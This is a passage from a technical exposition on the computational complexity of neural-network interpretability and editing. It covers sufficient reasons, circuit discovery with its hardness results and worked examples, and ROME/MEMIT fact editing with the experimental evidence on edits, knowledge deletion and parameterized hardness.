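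For networks, the global question is the easier one. The reason, given in *Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026), is that the smallest global set is unique if every combination of input values can occur. An input is relevant if two cases differ only in that input and get different outputs. Every global sufficient reason must contain all the relevant inputs, and these are enough on their own because changing the irrelevant inputs one at a time never changes the output.

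So there is no choice between competing sets. Listing k + 1 relevant inputs, each with its pair of cases, refutes the claim that k inputs suffice. This refutation is short, so the question is in coNP. For a single decision there are competing sets (the job with the home, or the job with the savings), so the local question for networks is one level higher, in Sigma-2-P.

The uniqueness disappears when some combinations of inputs can't occur. Simas describes a controller with two hazard sensors that must brake when both read 0 and continue when both read 1. If the sensors always agree, either one can be removed, but not both. Checking whether a given input can be removed is coNP-complete for systems described by Boolean circuits, even when every combination is possible. With restricted combinations, deciding whether some set of inputs within a budget suffices is Sigma-2-P-complete. The restricted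 case is probably the relevant one for most trained networks, since hardly any possible pixel grids are photographs and hardly any token strings are sentences.

Simas also gives a small example of what a test set can miss. A fixed classifier of handwritten digits reads an image as sixteen blocks, each with one of four values. Eleven of the blocks are enough to reproduce all its predictions on 510 distinct held-out images, but fifteen are needed to do so on all 4¹⁶ (about 4.3 billion) possible images. For each of the four extra blocks, two images that differ only in that block get different predictions.

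Simas could settle this without running 4.3 billion images because the classifier is built from a decision tree. Each leaf of the tree gives one prediction for a box of inputs, which is defined by a range of values for each block. A proposed deletion fails if two leaves with different predictions have boxes that overlap on every remaining block, so comparing pairs of leaves is enough. A general ReLU network doesn't come with a short list of boxes, and it can have exponentially many linear pieces. The preprint has a single author. The formal proof checker Lean has verified some of its finite statements, which Simas keeps separate from the complexity proofs.

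### Circuits inside the network

Interpretability researchers who look for circuits want to know which internal units produce a behaviour. Adolfi and colleagues define several versions of this question, which are easier to follow on a small network. It has two inputs x and y, each 0 or 1, and four hidden units:

a = max(0, x), b = max(0, 1 − x), c = max(0, y), d = max(0, 1 − y)

The network outputs yes if a + b + c + d is at least 1. The sum is always 2, so the output is always yes. On the input (1, 1), the units a and c have value 1 and the others have value 0. Leaving the inputs and the output in place, the definitions work out as follows for that input:

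- A sufficient circuit gives the network's output when one removes every other unit. The unit a is a sufficient circuit by itself, and so is c.
- A necessary circuit shares at least one unit with every sufficient circuit. The smallest one here is {a, c}.
- Circuit ablation looks for units whose removal from the full network changes the output. Removing a and c turns the yes into a no. Removing only a has no effect, because c still supplies enough.
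- Circuit clamping looks for units that change the output when one fixes them at a chosen value, for example a and c at 0.
- Circuit patching copies activations from one run into another. One runs the network on an input that gives the desired output, records the activations, and pastes those of a few chosen units into runs on other inputs. The chosen units form a patched circuit if the other inputs then give the desired output too. (The example network has nothing to patch, since it always outputs yes.)

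Sufficiency tests the units in isolation, while ablation, clamping and patching test them inside the rest of the network. The results can differ a good deal when a network has spare capacity. In the example, a is enough to produce the output, yet removing it doesn't change the output. Adolfi and colleagues therefore also ask about robustness, meaning whether the output stays the same after removing any k units from a given group.

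Each question has a local and a global form.

| Question | Local | Global |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a sufficient circuit with at most u units? | NP-complete | Sigma-2-P-complete |
| Is there a necessary circuit with at most k units? | NP-hard, in Sigma-2-P | NP-hard, in Sigma-2-P |
| Does removing some u units change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Sigma-2-P |
| Does clamping some u units change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Sigma-2-P |
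| Does patching some k units give the desired output? | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Sigma-2-P |
| Does the output survive the loss of any k units in a group? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| How many sufficient circuits are there? | #P-complete | #P-hard |
| Which units respond to a given concept? | in P | open |
| Find a quasi-minimal sufficient circuit | in P | open |
| Find a quasi-minimal patched circuit | in P | open |

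The upper bound for global necessary circuits looks doubtful. As defined, the problem is to decide whether there is a set of units such that every circuit avoiding it fails on some input. This has the form "there is, for every, there is", which belongs one level above Sigma-2-P, so placing the problem in Sigma-2-P would take a further argument. This doubt does not affect the NP-hardness result.

Adolfi and colleagues included the counting question because a search program might find a good circuit by luck if there were many of them. But counting good circuits exactly is at least as hard as finding one.

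### Hiding a group of friends in a network

Adolfi and colleagues prove in their appendix that sufficient circuits are hard to find. They use a reduction from the clique problem, the problem of deciding whether a graph contains k points that are all joined to one another, which is NP-complete.

In outline, the network has one input unit, then a unit for each point, then a unit for each line, then one output unit. On the input 1, every point unit takes the value 1. The unit for a line between points i and j computes

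max(0, pᵢ + pⱼ − 1)

which is 1 if both of its point units are present and 0 if either is missing. The output is yes if at least k(k − 1)/2 line units have the value 1, which is the number of lines in a clique of k points. The full network outputs yes. (A graph with fewer lines than that contains no such clique, so one can set it aside at the start.)

Now ask for a sufficient circuit with at most

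1 + k + k(k − 1)/2 + 1

units. It must contain the input, the output and at least k(k − 1)/2 working line units, which leaves room for only k point units. Each working line needs both its end points, and k points can have k(k − 1)/2 lines between them only if every pair is joined. A circuit of this size therefore exists exactly when the graph contains a clique of k points.

For example, suppose the points are A, B, C and D, and the lines are AB, BC, AC and CD. With k = 3, the network has ten units and the budget is eight. The circuit consists of the input, the units for A, B and C, the units for the three lines between them, and the output. If the four lines form a square instead, any three of them touch all four points, so the smallest sufficient circuit has nine units, one more than the budget.

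The difficulty comes from the overlaps, not from depth or extreme weights, since the network has only two hidden layers and all its weights are small. A point unit is worth keeping only if the right other point units are kept too, so no score assigned to the units one by one can guide the choice. In the lender's perceptron, by contrast, each input contributed a fixed amount regardless of the others.

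### One input or all inputs

A proposed circuit for one input is easy to check by removing the other units, running the network once and comparing the outputs. The circuit serves as its own certificate, so deciding whether such a circuit exists is in NP. Checking a proposed circuit for all inputs is much harder, because it requires showing that the circuit and the original network agree on every input. Wurm's proof for comparing networks shows that this problem is coNP-complete in general.

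In the four-unit network, one unit is enough for each input taken alone, but no single unit works for all four inputs, because each unit is 0 on half of them. The smallest global circuits are {a, b} and {c, d}. These have no unit in common, so one has to choose between them, and the shortcut that made global questions about inputs easier doesn't work for units.

With more inputs, a network can have units that each detect a combination, such as "x and not y and z", and output yes if any unit is active. If every input activates at least one unit, the network always outputs yes, and a small global circuit is a small selection of combinations that still covers every input. There are exponentially many selections, and testing each one means searching exponentially many inputs for one it doesn't cover. Because the global question is Sigma-2-P-complete, these two searches can't be reduced to one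 in the worst case unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses.

Satisfiability solvers are often fast on large instances, even though satisfiability is NP-complete. The local question is in NP, so one can efficiently translate it into a satisfiability problem and run a solver on it. No such translation exists for the global question unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. One could still alternate between two solvers. The first proposes a circuit that works on a list of inputs, and the second looks for an input where the circuit fails, which is then added to the list. This ends after a few rounds on the four-unit network, but in general the number of rounds is not guaranteed to be small.

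Adolfi and colleagues argue that their separation between local and global questions partly explains interpretability illusions, where a simplified version of a model matches it on a dataset but fails elsewhere. For example, if a test set for the four-unit network contains only inputs with x = 1, the circuit {a} passes every test, but it outputs no whenever x = 0. Adolfi and colleagues also conjecture that similar separations hold for their other questions.

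The circuit {a} fails because the test inputs were unrepresentative, which would happen even if global circuits were easy to find. The theorem shows that no efficient general method can avoid this problem, either by finding a small circuit with a global guarantee or by testing the guarantee afterwards. Only experiments can show how often published circuits are wrong outside their test data.

### What one can find quickly

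Some of the questions have efficient algorithms. One is which units respond to a given concept. Adolfi and colleagues call these units gnostic neurons, a term from neuroscience. The user supplies a threshold and two lists of inputs, the first containing the concept and the second not. A unit qualifies if its activation reaches the threshold on every input in the first list and stays below it on every input in the second.

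To find all such units, one can run the network on each input and check every unit's activation. With 1,000 pictures of dogs, 1,000 other pictures and a million units, this takes 2,000 forward passes and at most two billion comparisons, which is easy for a computer. The problem stays in P if intervening on a unit must also change the network's behaviour, because that only adds another test per unit.

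The algorithm is efficient because its guarantee is weak. The guarantee covers only the supplied pictures, so a unit that picks out all the dogs in them may be responding to grass. The algorithm also checks units one at a time, so it would miss a concept that the network represents by a combination of units, none of which reaches the threshold reliably. It is not known whether there is an efficient algorithm for a version that covers all possible inputs.

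The other efficient algorithm finds a quasi-minimal circuit, which is a sufficient circuit with one known unit, called the breaking point, whose removal stops the circuit from giving the right output. The other units may or may not be needed.

Consider a network with five hidden units, p, q, r, s and t, which on the given input contribute 1, 1, 3, 1 and 1 to the output. The output is yes if the total is at least 3. The algorithm is a binary search:

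1. Put the units in some order for removal, say p, q, r, s, t. With no units removed the total is 7 and the output is yes. With all of them removed the total is 0 and the output is no. Somewhere along the way, removing one more unit must turn a yes into a no.
2. Try a point near the middle. With p and q removed, the total is 5 and the output is still yes, so a switch lies somewhere between two and five removals.
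3. Try the first four removals. Only t is left, the total is 1 and the output is no, so a switch lies between two and four.
4. Try the first three. The total of s and t is 2 and the output is no.
5. The output is yes after two removals and no after three. Return the circuit {r, s, t} with r as its breaking point.

The search works even if the output switches back and forth several times, because it always keeps a yes at one end and a no at the other. Each test halves the distance between them, so a network with a million units needs about 20 tests, each a single forward pass. The search requires only that removing every unit changes the output. If it doesn't, the empty set is already a sufficient circuit, and it contains no unit whose removal could break it.

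In the example, r alone would have been enough, so s and t are superfluous, but the algorithm does not indicate this. The size of the result depends heavily on the order of removal. If the same procedure starts with the weak units, in the order p, q, s, t, r, it returns {r}, the smallest possible circuit. If it starts with r, in the order r, p, q, s, t, it returns {q, s, t}. This circuit has no superfluous units, since removing any of the three reduces the total to 2, but it is three times as large as necessary. Adolfi and colleagues point out that one can choose the order using weights or gradients, which may help in practice but does not guarantee anything about the circuit's size.

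The user therefore cannot claim that the circuit is small, that all of it matters or that it is the only one. The circuit is guaranteed only to reproduce the output on the given input and to contain one known breaking point, where an intervention is certain to have an effect. This is enough for some purposes, but an engineer who wants to disable a behaviour cannot rely on the breaking point, because the guarantee applies to the circuit in isolation. In the full network, removing r leaves a total of 4, and the output is still yes.

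If we remove single units from the circuit until every further removal changes the output, we may also stop too early, because the remaining circuit can still contain a smaller one that gives the same output. Suppose the output is a plain sum that must stay exactly the same, and three units contribute 3, 2 and −2. Removing any one of them changes the total, but removing the last two together leaves it at 3. Adolfi and colleagues leave open whether some efficient algorithm always finds a circuit with no smaller sufficient circuit inside it when the circuit's size is unrestricted.

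The same binary search finds quasi-minimal patched circuits, except that the algorithm gradually stops pasting in the recorded activations until the desired output is lost on at least one of the listed inputs. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that existing circuit-finding programs, some of which delete one component at a time and keep the deletion if the behaviour barely changes, are in effect solving quasi-minimal problems. This would explain why they produce circuits that work on the data but contain unnecessary parts. The explanation is plausible, but the paper does not test it with an experiment.

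### Which networks and units the proofs cover

These circuit theorems concern multilayer perceptrons in which each neuron is a separate unit. Transformers contain multilayer perceptrons, so Adolfi and colleagues argue that the results are relevant to searches for circuits of individual neurons in language models. Many researchers work with larger parts, such as attention heads or layers, or with features that another program has extracted from the activations. Searching over a few hundred large parts is a smaller problem than searching over millions of neurons. The proofs let the number of units grow without limit and do not determine how much computation a search of a given size requires.

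Most of the definitions also remove a unit by setting its output to zero. Critics point out that zero is an arbitrary value the unit may never take in normal operation, so the rest of the network receives activations unlike any that occurred in training. Researchers often use the unit's average activation instead, or its activation on another input. The patching theorems cover substitution from another input, and the problem stays NP-complete for a given list of inputs.

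The definitions of sufficiency and patching also require the outputs to match exactly, and some of the constructions use networks with only a yes-or-no output. Researchers studying language models usually accept a circuit that reproduces most of the difference in score between two possible next words. Adolfi and colleagues prove that their hard problems are also hard to approximate in several senses, but these approximations relax the size of the circuit or how often the algorithm may err. They leave approximating the network's output to future work.

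## Editing a network in theory and in practice

Suppose a company moves its head office from Lyon to Geneva, and an engineer wants to update a language model that still places the office in Lyon. The edited model should give the new location and get the consequences right, such as that the head office is now in Switzerland. It should answer all other questions as before, including questions about other companies in Lyon.

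Producing the new answer takes little computation if no other answers need to be preserved. The engineer can raise the constant added to the score for "Geneva" until it beats the score of every other word, but the model will then answer every question with "Geneva". Guaranteeing that everything else stays unchanged is hard because the guarantee must cover every other input. Even checking a finished edit requires deciding whether the old and new networks agree throughout a region of inputs, which is coNP-complete in general. Handling the consequences of the new answer takes additional work, since someone has to identify them before changing any weights.

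### Why unknown weights are harder than unknown inputs

When weights in several layers are unknown, the network multiplies unknowns by each other and the constraints become polynomial. Wurm uses these products in his proof that checking under uncertain weights is ∃ℝ-complete even without nonlinear units. He starts from a problem already known to be ∃ℝ-complete. It has unknowns confined to short intervals between ½ and 2, and constraints of the two forms x + y = z and x · y = 1, and it asks whether all the constraints can hold at once. The matching network has a single input, fixed at 1, and its units only pass on their weighted sums:

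- For each unknown, one unit reads the input through its own weight, so the value of the unit equals the weight.
- For a sum, the condition on the outputs requires the values of the three units to satisfy x + y = z.
- For a product, a new weight q appears in two places. It connects the input to one unit, which therefore has the value q, and it connects the unit for x to another, which has the value qx. The output condition requires q = y and qx = 1, so x · y = 1.

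The constraints x + x = y and x · y = 1 together give 2x² = 1, so x is 1/√2 and y is √2. Every number in the network's description is a fraction, but the only weights that work are irrational. Short fractions can therefore serve as certificates when only the inputs are unknown, but not here.

Wurm presents the theorem as a result about faults, such as flipped bits in memory or analogue chips that store each weight imprecisely. But the input is fixed in his construction, so the theorem also applies to the editing problem of deciding whether the weights can change, each within its own tolerance, so that this one input produces outputs that satisfy the given equations. Even getting the new answer is therefore hard in the worst case if the editor may change each weight only slightly. The problem remains ∃ℝ-complete when the tolerances shrink in inverse proportion to any fixed power of the number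 of weights.

The proof needs the weight q to appear twice to force two weights to be equal. The question is still open for networks without such reuse, and for a single uncertain weight. Reuse is common in practice, since convolutional networks apply the same weights across an image and transformers do so at every position in a text.

Training is a similar search, with a list of examples in place of the output condition. The proof in *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete* relies on specially designed architectures, but the paper conjectures that training is just as hard for fully connected networks, in which every unit feeds every unit of the next layer. Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues (2022), in *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete*, proved this for ReLU networks with only two inputs and two outputs. According to Schaefer, Cardinal and Miltzow (2024), in *The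 Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class*, Zhang showed in 1992 that training is ∃ℝ-complete when some of the weights are given in advance. An editor who freezes most of a network and adjusts the rest faces this version of the problem.

Wurm's repair problem requires a guarantee about every input, unlike these training problems. If the new weights have to come from a finite grid, repair is in Sigma-2-P, because one can guess the weights and then check the result. If the weights can be any real numbers, the problem is to decide whether some choice of weights satisfies polynomial conditions for every real input. That puts repair in the class ∃∀ℝ, one level above ∃ℝ.

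Wurm proves only these upper bounds and conjectures completeness in both cases. He also warns that repair tools often search over real numbers and then round, which changes the problem. In the example above, rounding 1/√2 to any number of digits breaks the equations.

### Edits that stay linear

An editor who changes only one layer avoids multiplying unknowns by each other. The earlier edit to the tent network, which raised the output at x = 1 to 0.5, is an example. Let the output be w₁h₁ + w₂h₂, and suppose that it must stay at 0.25 at x = 0.25. This gives two linear equations,

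w₁ + w₂ = 0.5 and 0.25w₁ = 0.25

with the solution w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −0.5. If the output at x = 0.75 must also stay at 0.25, there is a third equation, 0.75w₁ + 0.5w₂ = 0.25, which the solution violates. No change to this layer meets all three requirements, and an efficient program can report that.

A change to a hidden layer can also switch later units on or off, which makes the effect on the output nonlinear. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, avoid this by keeping two copies of the network. The original copy determines which units are on, and the edited copy computes the values. With the on/off pattern fixed, the output depends linearly on changes to a single layer. A linear program then finds the smallest change that gives the required outputs on a finite list of inputs, or shows that none exists. The guarantee covers only those inputs, though keeping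 the change small helps preserve the network's other behaviour.

### The update behind ROME and MEMIT

The best-known editors for language models solve an even simpler linear problem. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced one called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They first looked for where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, retrieves facts. Using a form of patching, they added noise to the subject of a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", then restored the original activations one at a time to find which ones brought back the answer "Seattle".

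Over about 1,000 statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one activation vector in a middle layer, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of this effect came from the feed-forward block, the part of each layer that processes one position at a time. The block's last step multiplies a matrix W by a list of activations. Meng and colleagues treat this step as a memory in which the list of activations is a key that represents the subject, and the product is a value that holds facts about it.

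To change a fact, they need a new matrix that sends the subject's key k\* to a new value v\* and disturbs the values of other keys as little as possible. Write the new matrix as W + Δ. The edit shifts the value of any key k by Δk, so the problem is to minimise the total of |Δk|² over a sample of stored keys, subject to

Δk\* = r, where r = v\* − Wk\*

Let C be the sum of kkᵀ over the stored keys. If d is a row of Δ, written as a column, that row contributes dᵀCd to the total, and its product with k\* must equal the matching entry of r. One can treat the rows separately. At the minimum, Cd must be a multiple of k\*, so d is a multiple of C⁻¹k\*, and the constraint determines which multiple. Putting the rows together gives

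Δ = r (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

Every row of Δ is a multiple of the same vector, which is what "rank one" means. The value of any other key k shifts by r times the number

(k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

Suppose W is the 2-by-2 identity matrix, which returns every key unchanged, and the edit should send (1, 0) to (0, 1). Then r = (−1, 1). If the stored keys are (1, 0) and (0, 1), C is also the identity, and the new matrix has rows (0, 0) and (1, 1). It still returns (0, 1) unchanged, but it now sends (1, 1) to (0, 2).

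| Key | Old value | New value, stored keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) | New value, (1, 1) stored as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (½, ½) |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 2) | (½, 1½) |

Because (1, 1) is the sum of (1, 0) and (0, 1), any matrix that changes the value of (1, 0) must also change the value of (0, 1) or (1, 1). If (1, 1) is among the stored keys, as in the last column, the update splits the unwanted change between those two values, which reduces their total squared shift from 2 to 1.

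The formula takes little compute because it leaves out the difficult parts of the network. Meng and colleagues freeze the earlier layers, so the keys are constants. They compute k\* by averaging the subject's activations over 50 short random openings. They then use gradient descent to search for a v\* that makes the later layers produce the new answer while keeping predictions for "[subject] is a" nearly the same, but this search isn't guaranteed to succeed.

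MEMIT extends the method to many facts at once. It minimises a weighted sum of the errors on the new and stored values instead of enforcing the exact constraint, and this problem also has a closed-form solution. Gupta, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation*, report that preparing C for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, took 36 hours on one GPU because MEMIT's developers used about 44 million keys for each layer. Gupta, Lu and colleagues got similar results with less than 0.3% of those keys.

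Keys in GPT-2 XL have 6,400 coordinates, so an edit that exactly preserved the values of 6,400 linearly independent keys would change nothing. Adjusting one matrix can keep the disturbance to other facts small on average, but it cannot exactly preserve an unlimited number of them.

### What should follow from a new fact

Long before language models existed, philosophers and logicians studied how beliefs should change in response to new information, a subject called belief revision. Suppose someone believes that a tower is in Paris and that Paris is in France, and then learns that the tower is not in France. They must give up one of the two old beliefs, but logic does not determine which. With n separate conflicts like this, there are 2ⁿ ways to restore consistency. A cautious reasoner accepts a conclusion only if it follows from the new information plus each of the largest sets of old beliefs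 consistent with that information, taken one at a time.

Testing a conclusion in this way combines two searches, one over the sets of surviving beliefs and one over the situations that each set allows. In *On the Complexity of Propositional Knowledge Base Revision, Updates, and Counterfactuals*, Eiter and Gottlob (1992) proved that for most of the standard definitions of revision, the problem is complete for Pi-2-P. This class is the mirror image of Sigma-2-P and contains questions of the form "for every A, is there a B such that ...". Their theorem concerns lists of logical formulas rather than networks, so even a perfectly readable database of beliefs would have the same problem.

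The definitions that Eiter and Gottlob studied specify the right answer, but no such definition exists for most edits to language models. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) lists twelve open problems, several of which concern what an edit should achieve. If a model learns that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots, it could conclude that both are American, both are Canadian or both come from somewhere else, and researchers have no agreed way to assign probabilities to these possibilities. An edit that moves the Space Needle to London gives no source or context, so it is unclear whether someone moved the tower or the old records were wrong.

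*EVEDIT* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) shows that the consequences of an edit are undefined until someone says which old beliefs to hold fixed. Suppose the edit is "Lyon is near Osaka". By itself, this sentence does not contradict the belief that Lyon is in France or that Osaka is in Japan, so an editor who removes only what it directly contradicts will keep both beliefs. But together with the distance between the two countries, those beliefs contradict the edit. In classical logic, anything follows from an inconsistent set of beliefs.

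One experiment put edits of the form "city A is near city B" in a model's prompt and asked which country city A is in. The models became less certain of the country, and the drop appeared larger for models that reason better. Replacing the bare fact with a description of an event that would make it true made the models' answers more certain. Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, wrote the event descriptions, so its output in effect determined which old beliefs to keep.

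### What happens when people edit language models

Most experiments take a list of facts, change each one in the model and then test it on the edited question, paraphrases of that question, and questions about unrelated or neighbouring facts. Meng and colleagues used 10,000 records from zsRE, a question-answering dataset. ROME produced the new answer in 99.8% of cases, and ordinary fine-tuning of one layer in 99.6%. The unedited model got only about 24% of the unrelated questions right, so their score for leaving other facts alone was a weak test, because a change from one wrong answer to another did not affect it.

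Gupta and colleagues used CounterFact, a dataset of false statements that Meng and colleagues designed to be harder. An edit counts as successful if the new answer becomes more probable than the old one, even if a third answer is more probable than both. On one model, a version of ROME that can insert several facts at once succeeded on 99.9% of single edits and 94% of paraphrases, but only 66% of neighbouring facts stayed unchanged. When it inserted 1,024 facts together, it succeeded on 99% of edits and 92% of paraphrases, and 68% of neighbouring facts stayed unchanged. Batch size therefore made little difference to the damage to neighbouring facts, which was already substantial after one edit.

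Paraphrases do not test an edit's consequences, and edits do worse on tests that go beyond paraphrasing. In *Does Knowledge Localization Hold True?*, Wei, Yu and colleagues (2024) made two versions of each edit, one attached to the subject of a fact and one attached to the relation, such as "was born in". When they used ROME to edit GPT-J through the relation, tests of the relation always succeeded, but tests of the subject succeeded only 31% of the time. Edits through the subject carried over better, succeeding on 91% of the relation tests and 75% of their paraphrases. Wei, Yu and colleagues conclude that the model stores subject and relation knowledge separately. A simpler possible explanation is that ROME links the new output to a particular key, so a question that produces a different key at the edited layer does not trigger it.

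To test edits against exact answers, Hase and colleagues generated a large collection of noisy sentences from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and trained a language model on them from scratch. They also fitted a Bayesian model to the same data, which gives the exact probability that every related statement should have after an edit. The edited language model's probabilities consistently diverged from these targets, and its answers to related questions conflicted with each other.

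In *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER* (2026), Benz, Stöpler and colleagues compare the internals of GPT-2 XL before and after single ROME edits. The unedited model completes "Elon Musk was born in" with "South Africa", and words related to that answer first enter the top ten candidates at layer 39. After an edit to "Germany", the new answer already ranks first at layer 24. If the edit had simply replaced the stored birthplace, the new answer should emerge at about the same depth as the old one.

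A single edit placing China in Antarctica raised the model's perplexity, a standard measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, fifty-fold. Similar edits about Sri Lanka and Germany did no such damage. Earlier researchers had found that this kind of collapse occurs when the subject is a single token at the start of the prompt, as "China" is here, and had traced it to the denominator in the update formula.

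Finally, Benz and colleagues repeated the search for the layer that holds a fact, using different wordings of the fact. For the location of the Eiffel Tower, the search returned layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the wording. These case studies were chosen to demonstrate a software tool and used only a few prompts on a model from 2019, so they don't show how common such effects are.

In *Understanding Language Model Circuits through Knowledge Editing*, Ge, Rudzicz and Zhu (2024) found another mismatch between where a model handles facts and where it is easy to edit. They split the weights of the smaller GPT-2 into the half that matters most for a task and the other half, then tried to teach each half 198 false statements such as "a British Shorthair is a kind of dog". The half that was better at the original facts was harder to edit, although editing the whole model worked best.

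Damage after thousands of edits is a separate problem. In *Massive Editing for Large Language Models Based on Dynamic Weight Generation*, Wan, Lao and colleagues (2025) inserted between 1,024 and 10,000 facts into Phi-2, GPT-J and Llama-3 (2.7, 6 and 8 billion weights). They used a stricter test for damage, counting any changed answer to an unrelated question, even if the old answer was wrong. MEMIT and the other methods they compared got worse as the number of edits grew. The researchers attribute this to limited capacity in the edited weights and to interference that builds up with each change.

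Their own method leaves the original weights unchanged. A small network classifies whether a question concerns an edited fact. If it does, a second network generates the weights of one extra neuron for that question. Otherwise the extra neuron has zero weights and the original model answers as before. This method did better than the others at every size they tested, though its scores also fell as the number of edits rose. The method's developers ran the comparison themselves, and their tests cover paraphrases and unrelated facts but not the consequences of an edited fact.

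### Hardness, an unclear goal or a weak method

Computational hardness explains little of why the edits failed in these experiments. Guaranteeing that an edit leaves every other input unchanged is computationally hard, but the edits failed even on short lists of questions, which can be checked by running the model. Fitting a finite list is also ∃ℝ-complete in the worst case, yet plain fine-tuning produced the new answer almost every time.

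The collapses come from a weak method. In *Rebuilding ROME*, Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024) propose a revised version of the same update as a remedy, which would be pointless if the edits themselves were infeasible. The damage to neighbouring facts also comes from the method. Some disturbance is unavoidable when one matrix stores everything, as the 2-by-2 example shows, but an editor does not have to put new facts in that matrix. The results of Wan and colleagues suggest that keeping them in a separate store can avoid much of the damage, and even 10,000 corrected answers fit in a small lookup table.

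Failures on implied facts are harder to interpret because the goal of many edits in the usual datasets is unclear, and a low score may mean only that the model and the people who wrote the test resolved the ambiguity differently. The experiment with the Bayesian model avoids this problem because the right probabilities are well defined and a program had already computed them. The edits still failed, which again suggests that the method is at fault. ROME changes the output for one key, and nothing in its formula represents the other facts that ought to change, so the failures are unsurprising. However, this evidence comes from a small artificial world, and a better method would still need someone to specify what should follow from a real edit.

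All these experiments also used models far smaller than current leading systems. A larger model might infer more of an edit's consequences itself, or it might become more uncertain after a bare edit, if Liu and colleagues are right about stronger reasoners.

### Deleting knowledge

Hardness matters much more when the aim is to remove information than when it is to replace it. After replacing Lyon with Geneva, the engineer can check the edit by asking about the office. Someone who deletes a home address from a model must make sure that no prompt produces it. Feng and Stiller proved that certifying this property, called non-leakage, is coNP-complete even when the model uses no randomness.

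Finding a suitable deletion adds a search over weights to this check. Wurm's watermark-removal problem is similar: a thief tries to remove the secret answers that identify a stolen network. If the new weights have a limited number of digits, this problem is in Sigma-2-P, and Wurm conjectures that it is complete for that class. The thief needs to change the answer to only one input from a known list. Deletion is stricter in this respect because it has to work for every prompt that could bring out the information, and nobody has a list of those prompts.

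Deleting a fact can also conflict with leaving everything else unchanged. A model edited to stop outputting an address may still contain the street, the colour of the door and the shop opposite, which a user could combine to find the house. Removing those details too would destroy knowledge that the engineer may have wanted to keep, so, as in belief revision, someone has to choose what to give up.

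The replacement experiments give some reason to expect that old information survives. Edits through the relation often failed to carry over to the subject, and in GPT-2 XL the new birthplace appeared fifteen layers earlier than the old one had. This would be consistent with the old association remaining in the network and the new answer simply appearing before it, though Benz and colleagues did not test whether the old association remained.

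If the developer publishes the weights, other people can change them too, so a lasting deletion would have to hold for every allowed prompt and every small change to the weights. Wurm studies a problem of this form for ReLU networks that reuse weights, which is to decide whether the output stays acceptable for all allowed inputs and all weights within given tolerances. He proves that this problem is complete for ∀ℝ, the class of problems whose complements are in ∃ℝ, for any tolerances his theorem allows, however narrow.

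## Whether the hardness survives approximation, small parameters and noise

All the theorems so far concern the worst case, but nobody trains a network to encode a logic puzzle. Satisfiability is also hard in the worst case, yet engineers who check chip designs routinely solve instances with hundreds of thousands of variables, because those instances have structure that contrived ones lack. Trained networks may have helpful structure too.

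The objection is hard to assess until someone specifies the structure. The circuits people look for might be small, or an approximate answer might be enough. The hard networks might depend on finely balanced weights that training would never produce. The difficulty might also come from idealised arithmetic or from inputs that never occur in practice. Theorists have studied each of these possibilities, and most of their results are discouraging.

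### Small circuits in shallow networks

Suppose we are looking for something of size k = 10 in a network with n = 1,000 units. At a billion steps a second, an algorithm that takes 2ᵏ × n steps finishes in about a millisecond, while one that takes nᵏ steps needs over 30 trillion years. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable (FPT) if some algorithm solves it in f(k) × nᶜ steps, where f can be any function of k and c is a constant that doesn't depend on k. W[1]-hard problems have no such algorithm, assuming that FPT differs from W[1]. The standard example is finding a clique of size k in a graph.

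The clique network from the proof about sufficient circuits has two hidden layers, one input, one output and weights of 1. The circuit to be found has 2 + k + k(k − 1)/2 units, which depends only on the clique size k. An algorithm that quickly found small circuits in shallow networks would therefore also find small cliques quickly. Adolfi and colleagues conclude that finding a sufficient circuit stays W[1]-hard even when the network's depth, its weights and constants, its numbers of inputs and outputs, and the size of the circuit are all small at once. Only the width of the network has to grow. For scale, a network with a million units has about 4 × 10¹⁰¹ subsets of 20 units.

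Ablation, clamping, patching and necessary circuits also stay hard when the depth, the weights, the number of outputs and the requested set of units are all small. Patching is W[2]-hard, which puts it one level higher in a series of classes that theorists believe to be distinct. Making a network shallow is therefore not enough to make its circuits easy to find.

Robustness, meaning that the output stays the same when any k units from a chosen group are removed, is the exception. For a given input and a group of 20 units, a program can try all of the roughly one million subsets with one forward pass each. The rest of the network can be any size, because it affects only how long each pass takes. An engineer with a short list of suspect units can therefore already run this check.

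For the version that covers every input, Adolfi and colleagues say in their text that a small group is enough to make the problem tractable, but in their summary table they also require the number of inputs to be small. The table must be right unless P equals NP. Wurm's clause-counting construction has a unit g that reaches 1 on some input if the formula is satisfiable and is 0 on every input otherwise. If the network outputs yes when g is at least ½, removing g changes some answer exactly when the formula is satisfiable, so the problem is already hard for a group of one unit.

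### Networks with few inputs

The number of inputs, d, is a natural quantity to keep small when checking a network. Suppose a network has two inputs and one hidden layer of 1,000 units. Each unit switches on or off along a line in the plane, and 1,000 lines cut the plane into at most 500,501 regions. The network is linear within each region, so a program can find the largest output by solving one easy problem per region. With ten inputs, the maximum number of regions exceeds 10²³. For n units, this number grows roughly as nᵈ, so we would like an algorithm whose running time doesn't have d in the exponent of n.

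*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) proves that deciding whether a network with one hidden layer ever gives a positive output is W[1]-hard in the number of inputs. If FPT differs from W[1], the problem therefore has no fixed-parameter tractable algorithm for that parameter. Each further hidden layer raises the lower bound by one level, to W[2], W[3] and so on.

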